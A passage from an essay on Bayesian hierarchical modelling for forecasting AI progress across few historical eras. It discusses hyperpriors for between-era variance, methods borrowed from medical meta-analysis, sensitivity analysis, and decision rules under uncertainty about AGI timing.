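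Using fixed periods such as decades avoids choosing boundaries after the fact, but several decades can fall within one regime, which brings back the splitting problem. The forecaster could instead define an era as whatever follows a noticeable break, in both the past and the future. The estimate of τ then applies to future eras defined the same way, but only once a break has happened. A forecast for the next five years would also need the chance that a break occurs in that time.

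The forecast for the next era depends heavily on whether the model uses the order of the eras. From rates of 6 and 14 points a year, the exchangeable model, which ignores order, gives a central forecast of 10. Assuming that the rate rises by the same amount each time gives 22, and assuming the same factor gives 33. The compute record doesn't show which assumption is best, because its three rates rise and then fall, from 0.6 to 2.0 to 1.2 doublings a year.

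A natural reply is that forecasters can model known differences directly. If x_e is something known about each era, such as its level of investment or simply its place in the sequence, the middle line of the model becomes

θ_e ~ N(μ + βx_e, τ²)

Eras now need to be exchangeable only after allowing for x. This standard remedy loses little information about τ when there are many eras, but loses all of it when there are two. A suitable μ and β can match any two measured rates exactly, so with flat priors on both, the marginal likelihood is the same for every τ. The posterior for τ is therefore identical to the hyperprior, and the estimated era rates are just the measured ones, whatever τ is.

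With three eras, fitting a steady trend leaves one independent difference. For the three compute rates, again treated as exact, adding the trend widens the 95% interval for τ from 0.37–4.4 doublings a year to 0.40–29. The upper limit is then 72 times the lower, the same ratio as for two eras without a trend.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* has a related difficulty. It models reasoning as a separate component, which amounts to a known difference between models. Both components follow sigmoids, curves that rise quickly and then level off. Fitted to 15 record-setting models, the newest from November 2025, the reasoning curve has its turning point in June 2026. This date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve because it is more than six months beyond the data. A single sigmoid fits the same record more closely, but it has an advantage because it is fitted by minimising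 the error used in the comparison. Its turning point is in June 2025, and the faster progress since then is strong evidence against this curve.

An informative prior on β avoids using up the evidence from the two measured rates. In the running example, suppose the forecaster expects the later era to be 5 points a year faster than the earlier one and sets τ to 3. Pooling then moves the measured break of 8 halfway toward 5 instead of toward zero, giving 6.5 points instead of 4. An expected break of 10 would give 9, which is more than the forecaster measured. The expectation has to come from something other than the two rates, such as how investment affected progress in other fields. A forecaster who expects a faster later era only because deep learning was fast counts the same evidence twice.

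## Ways to supply the missing information

Two or three eras are too few to determine τ, so a forecaster has to get information about it elsewhere or show how much the forecast depends on τ. Most methods for doing this come from medical meta-analysis.

### Borrowing the variance from past cases

One remedy is to look at how much trials disagreed in earlier meta-analyses. A simple tally of published estimates of τ would mislead, because many of them are zero even where the trials truly differ. Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, go back to the results of the individual trials and add a level to the hierarchical model:

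τ_j ~ half-normal with scale A

A ~ uniform between zero and a large upper limit

Here τ_j is the spread between trials in past meta-analysis j. Fitting all the past meta-analyses together gives an estimate of A, which is used to predict τ for the next meta-analysis. That prediction becomes the new hyperprior.

The example uses 40 meta-analyses, covering 131 studies, from reports by IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments. With effects measured as log odds ratios, A was about 0.22. The predicted τ had a median of 0.14 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.46. Röver and colleagues tried four families of distributions for τ_j. The half-normal fitted best and the heavy-tailed half-Cauchy fitted worst, so very large spreads were rarer in this collection than a heavy tail implies.

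They then applied the hyperprior to the next suitable IQWiG report, which combined two trials of a lung implant for severe emphysema. The posterior for τ barely differed from the hyperprior, with a median of 0.13 instead of 0.14, because nearly all the information about τ came from the 40 past meta-analyses. The 95% interval for the average effect was about 8% wider than in the original report, which had estimated τ as zero.

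The method needs a fairly large collection of past meta-analyses. With only the 20 most recent, the best-matching half-normal had a scale of 0.31. The scale rose to 0.56 with ten and 0.82 with five, because so few cases can't rule out large spreads. Analysts already regard a scale of 0.5 as cautious for this kind of outcome, so ten or fewer past cases added nothing to what they would already assume.

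A forecaster of AI could try the same thing with other technologies. Each technology would need measured rates of progress, with standard errors, in at least two regimes. The forecaster would have to take logarithms of the rates, because a doubling of the pace means the same thing for an AI index as for the price of solar panels, while a change in points a year does not. Some suitable examples exist. The cost of sequencing DNA began to fall much faster around 2008, when new methods replaced old ones, and the clock speeds of computer processors almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s. But technology data sets usually record cost or performance over time without dividing the record into regimes. The forecaster would have to draw the boundaries by the same rule for every technology, and would have to include technologies that progressed steadily, because a list of famous breaks would exaggerate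 τ.

Data from other technologies could narrow the interval for τ considerably. If twenty technologies each supplied one exactly measured change of rate, and all had the same τ, the upper limit of the 95% interval would be 1.9 times the lower limit. With two eras of AI alone, the upper limit is 72 times the lower limit.

Whether AI belongs in the collection is harder to settle. Two regimes whose rates differ by a factor of two have a realised spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The farming and industrial economies in Hanson's preferred model, whose growth rates differ by a factor of about 140, have a spread of 3.5. Someone who sees AI as one more technology will want a collection with small differences like the first, while someone who expects AI to automate research and then most other work may think a collection of economic eras like Hanson's is closer, although it has only a few members.

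When the past record may not be relevant, Röver and colleagues suggest hedging by giving some probability to a hyperprior based on that record and the rest to a vague one. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a half-normal with a scale of 1 point a year, taken from other technologies, and 20% to a half-normal with a scale of 20. In the running example, 1.9 of the 8 points remain. The data can also shift the two weights, but here the vague component moves only from 20% to 20.4%. The forecaster can't tell from two eras whether AI resembles the other technologies, so the hedge depends on how well the forecaster chose the 80%.

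### Turning a belief into a scale

Without a collection of past cases, the forecaster can choose the scale of a half-normal by asking how large a ratio between two eras' rates would be surprising. Let R be a ratio that two eras have only a 5% chance of exceeding, in either direction. If τ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate, and its hyperprior is half-normal with scale A, the difference between two eras' log rates has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.09 × A. The scale is therefore

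A = log R / 3.09

with log the natural logarithm. A forecaster who would be surprised by a tenfold ratio gets a scale of 2.30/3.09, or about 0.75. For a threefold ratio the scale is 0.36.

A less careful conversion gives a different scale. The forecaster might first find the τ at which 5% of ratios exceed ten, which is 0.83, and then set the scale so that τ has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.83. This gives a scale of 0.42, but in effect it counts the 5% tail twice, once for the ratios and once for τ. In their guide to weakly informative priors, Röver and colleagues report two published analyses that diverged in this way. Both assumed that 95% of trials have an effect between half and twice the average, but one arrived at a scale of 0.18 and the other at 0.32.

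In the running example, the measured rates differ by a factor of 2.3. The standard errors of their logarithms are roughly 0.5 for the older era and 0.21 for the current one, so pooling mostly changes the older era's estimate. With a scale of 0.75, the estimated rates are 8.3 and 13.2 points a year, a ratio of 1.6. With a scale of 0.42, they are 9.3 and 12.9, a ratio of 1.4. Stating the belief about ratios gives critics something concrete to dispute, though it doesn't measure how fast AI is progressing. It also exposes a limit on the method, because if R is above about 12, the scale exceeds 0.82 and the expected rate of the next era becomes infinite.

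A belief about how much eras differ needs support. Röver and colleagues suggest looking at variation within a study, for example between hospitals, since variation between studies will probably be larger. The closest equivalent for AI is variation between fields in the same era. Training compute doubled between 1.8 and 2.5 times a year in the three groups of fields that Sevilla and colleagues measured, which gives a spread of about 0.17 in the log rates. If eras differ more than fields do, a hyperprior with most of its probability below 0.17 would be too narrow, but this argument doesn't give an upper limit.

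Hindsight is a bigger problem. Most people choosing R today know that training compute grew more than three times as fast after 2010 as before. If they pick ten because a factor of three has already occurred, they count the same evidence twice. For meta-analyses, Röver and colleagues recommend writing down R before fitting the model. This prevents later adjustment, but what people already know about deep learning can still influence their choice.

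In simulations, the method works reasonably well when the belief is right. Friede and colleagues tested half-normal hyperpriors on pairs of trials and checked how often the 95% interval for the average effect contained the true value. With a scale of 0.5, coverage was reasonable for a true τ of up to 0.5 but fell considerably above that. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) reports the same pattern with the same hyperprior, with coverage close to 95% when the true τ was 0.4, higher when τ was smaller, and too low when it was larger.

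A 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over the prior, so it can contain it more often than that when τ is small and less often when τ is large. For two eras with standard errors of 3, the prior scale of 0.5 in Friede and colleagues' smallest trials corresponds to about 3.75 points a year. A forecaster who chose that scale could trust the interval for the average rate if the true τ were 3, but not if it were 10.

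The usual medical advice is to err toward a large τ, because underestimating it commonly does more harm than overestimating it. This is sensible for estimating an average effect but less clearly right for forecasting AI. As τ grows, the forecast for the next era widens without limit, and arrival models can give a high chance of AGI within a year that reflects only ignorance. A cautious forecaster has to decide whether underestimating or overestimating τ would be worse.

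### Giving each era its own prior

Some forecasters may prefer to drop the shared distribution and estimate each era separately. There is a respectable argument for this in statistical theory. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator has an expected error that is at least as low for every possible set of true values and lower for some. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, judged by total squared error, the ordinary unpooled estimates are admissible for one or two normal means but not for three or more. Five years later, he and Willard James published the James–Stein estimator, which beats them. For k means measured with the same standard error s, it multiplies every measurement by

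1 − (k − 2)s² / Σ y_e²

With two means, the factor is exactly one, so there is no shrinkage. Shrinking toward the eras' own average replaces k − 2 with k − 3 and each y_e with its distance from that average, so the guarantee starts at four eras.

Admissibility is a weaker property than it sounds. It means that no rival wins everywhere, and a rival may still win in all the cases that a forecaster considers likely. Suppose the forecaster always keeps a fraction B of the measured difference between two eras. The total expected squared error is lower than without pooling whenever the true break δ satisfies

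δ² < 2s² (1 + B) / (1 − B)

With s = 3 and B = ½, pooling reduces the total expected squared error if the true break is smaller than 7.3 points a year. If the eras were identical, the error would fall from 18 to 11.25. Above 7.3 points, pooling increases the error, and the increase grows with the square of the break. Whether pooling helps with two eras therefore depends on the likely size of the break, which is what τ was supposed to describe.

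Giving each era a separate prior still requires judgement, because the forecaster has to choose the priors. If each prior is flat, the estimates are the measured 6 and 14, just as with an infinite τ. If the current era has a normal prior centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5, its estimate becomes 12.9. This calculation is identical to a hierarchical model with τ = 5 and a known average of 10. The forecaster has had to choose two numbers for one era and needs at least another two for the next era, where the forecast is just the prior because there are no data.

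Separate priors make sense when the forecaster knows something specific about each period. For example, an estimate of the current rate could draw on planned investment or the supply of chips. But if the older era influenced the choice of 10, the forecaster has pooled the eras informally, with a weight that nobody can inspect.

IQWiG uses a rule that switches between the extremes. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (Pawel, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute fits a random-effects model, the medical name for a hierarchical one, only when it has at least five studies. With two, it pools completely unless the studies disagree substantially, in which case it describes the results qualitatively. Such a rule would be unstable if applied to AI with a conventional 5% significance test as the boundary. The measured difference of 8 points has a p-value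 of 0.06, so the forecaster would pool and estimate 10 points a year for both eras. If the current rate had been measured at 15 instead of 14, the p-value would be 0.03 and the estimate for the current era would jump from 10 to 15.

Pawel and colleagues test Edgington's method as an alternative that needs neither τ nor a prior. For any proposed common value, the method computes a one-sided p-value from each study and adds them up. Its 95% interval contains the values for which the sum is not extreme, and the interval widens when the studies disagree. In 1,226 pairs of studies from IQWiG, every interval contained both studies' estimates, and in 91% of pairs the method gave the same result as complete pooling on whether the average effect was statistically significant.

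In the running example, complete pooling gives an interval of 5.8 to 14.2 points a year, and the standard correction for uncertainty about τ gives −41 to 61. Edgington's method gives an interval between these in width, 3.7 to 16.3, but it is for a single value that summarises both eras. Most forecasts of AI need a separate estimate for the current era or a prediction for the next one, and the method provides neither.

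### Allowing for no break at all

A half-normal hyperprior assigns zero probability to τ being exactly zero. A forecaster who thinks the apparent break may be pure noise can add a separate "no break" hypothesis, in which τ is zero and both eras have the same rate. Under the "some break" hypothesis, τ has a hyperprior such as a half-normal with a scale of 5. The forecaster gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates these probabilities using L(τ), the marginal likelihood that Röver derives.

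For the second hypothesis, the forecaster averages that likelihood over the hyperprior:

K = ∫ L(τ) p(τ) dτ / L(0)

K is the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of a break. In the running example, numerical integration gives K = 1.55, so equal prior odds become 1.55 to 1, or a 61% probability of a break. If there was a break, pooling shrinks the measured 8-point difference between the eras to 4.4 points, and if there wasn't, the difference is zero. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.61 × 4.4, or about 2.7 points, which puts the older era at 8.7 points a year and the current era at 11.3.

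The data could not have moved the odds much further under any hyperprior, because the peak likelihood is only 1.9 times the likelihood at τ = 0. K therefore can't exceed 1.9, and a 50% prior probability of a break can't rise above 66%, so the answer stays close to the forecaster's prior. A prior of 80% gives a posterior of 86% and leaves 3.8 points, while a prior of 20% gives a posterior of 28% and leaves 1.2 points.

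The scale of the hyperprior also matters, in a less obvious way than before:

| Half-normal scale | Probability of a break, from even odds | Points left if there was a break | Points left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 61% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 53% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 31% | 7.1 | 2.2 |

A very wide hyperprior makes a break less probable. It puts much of its probability on breaks of tens or hundreds of points, which did not happen, while "no break" predicted something near zero and was not far off. Statisticians usually welcome this preference for hypotheses that make narrower predictions as a form of Occam's razor, but here it means that anyone who chooses a wide hyperprior to be neutral ends up favoring "no break". Going from a scale of 20 to a scale of 100 lowers the estimated break, whereas it would raise the estimate if "no break" were not included as a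 separate hypothesis. An infinitely wide hyperprior would give a break zero probability whatever the data.

The mixture is useful if "no break" is a serious possibility. AI is unlikely to have progressed at exactly the same rate in two periods with different methods and budgets, but "no break" can represent a difference too small to matter. Like the choice of hyperprior, the mixture has little effect when the rates are known precisely, as they are for training compute. For capability before 2012, the forecaster would have to choose a second number without help from the data.

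### Reporting a range

Instead of defending one hyperprior, a forecaster can publish the answer under several. The simplest version fixes τ at a few values. In the running example, the results are:

| τ (points a year) | Current rate, with 95% interval | Chance that the current era is faster than the older one | Chance that its rate is above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 (6.0 to 14.8) | 72% | 24% |
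| 3 | 12.0 (6.9 to 17.1) | 91% | 50% |
| 9 | 13.6 (7.9 to 19.3) | 96% | 71% |

The conclusion that progress sped up is fairly secure, because the table shows it is more likely than not under all three values of τ. The conclusion that the current rate is above 12 is not secure, because it depends on τ. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between quantitative sensitivity, where the numbers change, and qualitative sensitivity, where the conclusion or decision changes. The paper applies this distinction to forecasts of when global warming will reach 1.5°C. The date depended on the climate model used, but hardly at all on the emissions scenario or the choice between two priors, so the disagreement between climate models is the one worth resolving.

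The same check can make a result look more robust than it is if the analyst doesn't specify the decision it will inform. *bayprior* (2026) describes software that recalculates a result over a grid of priors. In its medical trial example, the probability that a treatment beats a 30% threshold ranges from 0.71 to 1 across these priors, and *bayprior* concludes that the fine details of the prior don't drive the result. But a regulator who wanted 95% certainty could approve or reject the treatment depending on those details.

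Fitting a large model many times can be slow. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, avoid refitting by reweighting the values already sampled from the posterior. They raise the prior density to a power α, which strengthens the prior if α is above one and weakens it if α is below one. Each sampled value's weight is its prior density raised to the power α − 1. In a hierarchical model, only the top-level prior should be scaled, since scaling the distribution of the era rates as well would count the change twice.

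For a half-normal hyperprior, power-scaling changes the scale from A to A/√α. In the running example, setting α to 2 lowers the scale from 5 to 3.5, the posterior mean of τ from 4.3 to 3.2, and the surviving break from 4.4 points to 3.6. Setting α to ½ instead raises them to 7.1, 5.6 and 5.1, respectively. The shifts in τ are about 0.4 and 0.5 of its posterior standard deviation. Kallioinen and colleagues' warning threshold corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations for a normal distribution, so this result would warrant a warning.

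They also scale the likelihood and compare the effect with that of scaling the prior. A posterior that responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood suggests that the data contain little information. One of their examples is a rare event that has not occurred in 100 observations, much like the situation of someone estimating an arrival rate for AGI. In a hierarchical model, however, scaling the likelihood imitates having more observations within each group. For AI, this is like measuring each era better, so the test can't show what adding more eras would do.

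*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends a cruder check, which is to compare the spread of the prior with the spread of the posterior. With a half-normal prior of scale 5, the standard deviation of τ is 3.0 before the data and 2.8 after, so the eras contributed little information about τ.

Power-scaling tests only priors close to the chosen one. Halving or doubling α changes the scale by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, while two reasonable forecasters might choose scales of 1 and 20. For a forecast based on two eras, the set of hyperpriors should cover the views that informed people hold, even if the resulting range is very wide.

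Statisticians disagree about what to do when a result is sensitive to the prior. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes both "objective" Bayesians, who look for formal rules for choosing priors, and "subjective" Bayesians, who treat priors as personal beliefs, in favour of routine sensitivity analysis. But sensitivity is not always a defect. *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2018) argues that if there are good reasons to think a parameter is mostly positive, a prior that makes negative values very unlikely protects the analysis from spurious data. On this view, a forecaster who can justify a small τ can reasonably use it even though a larger one would give a different answer.

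Kallioinen and colleagues take a similar position. Their method is meant to catch accidental problems with priors, and they warn against adjusting priors just to make its diagnostic messages disappear. In one of their examples, a model predicts body fat from 13 measurements and gives every coefficient the same prior. The prior looked harmless but was far too narrow for the wrist coefficient, because wrist size varies much less than the other measurements. Correcting it changed the coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. If the analysts had based the original prior on real knowledge, they might have been right to keep it.

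This defence is sound, but it applies to few current AI forecasts. If the rates are in index points a year, a default half-normal with a scale of 1 is arbitrary, because its width depends on the units of the index. A scale derived from a documented set of other technologies would be a reasoned choice, and a forecaster who used it could fairly ask critics to dispute the choice of technologies instead of pointing out that the answer depends on them. Until someone builds that set, most choices of scale will be somewhere between arbitrary and reasoned, so readers need to see the range of answers that different scales give.

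A reviewer of Davidson's report on AGI timelines objected to averaging over priors at all. A probability of one half can describe a coin known to be fair or a coin about which nothing is known, and combining many priors into one forecast hides that difference. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of probability distributions, each with a weight that changes as evidence arrives. The reviewer would then choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best one.

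Davidson replied with an example. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted distributions and far away in the other four. Averaging them gives investing an expected payoff of 0.6, which is less than 1, so the forecaster should not invest. But the worst regret from investing is 1 and the worst regret from not investing is 2, so under the cautious rule the forecaster should invest. Davidson accepted that the choice of rule can matter and said he had begun with the simplest version. To compare rules properly, he would have had to list the available actions and estimate their payoffs for different arrival dates.
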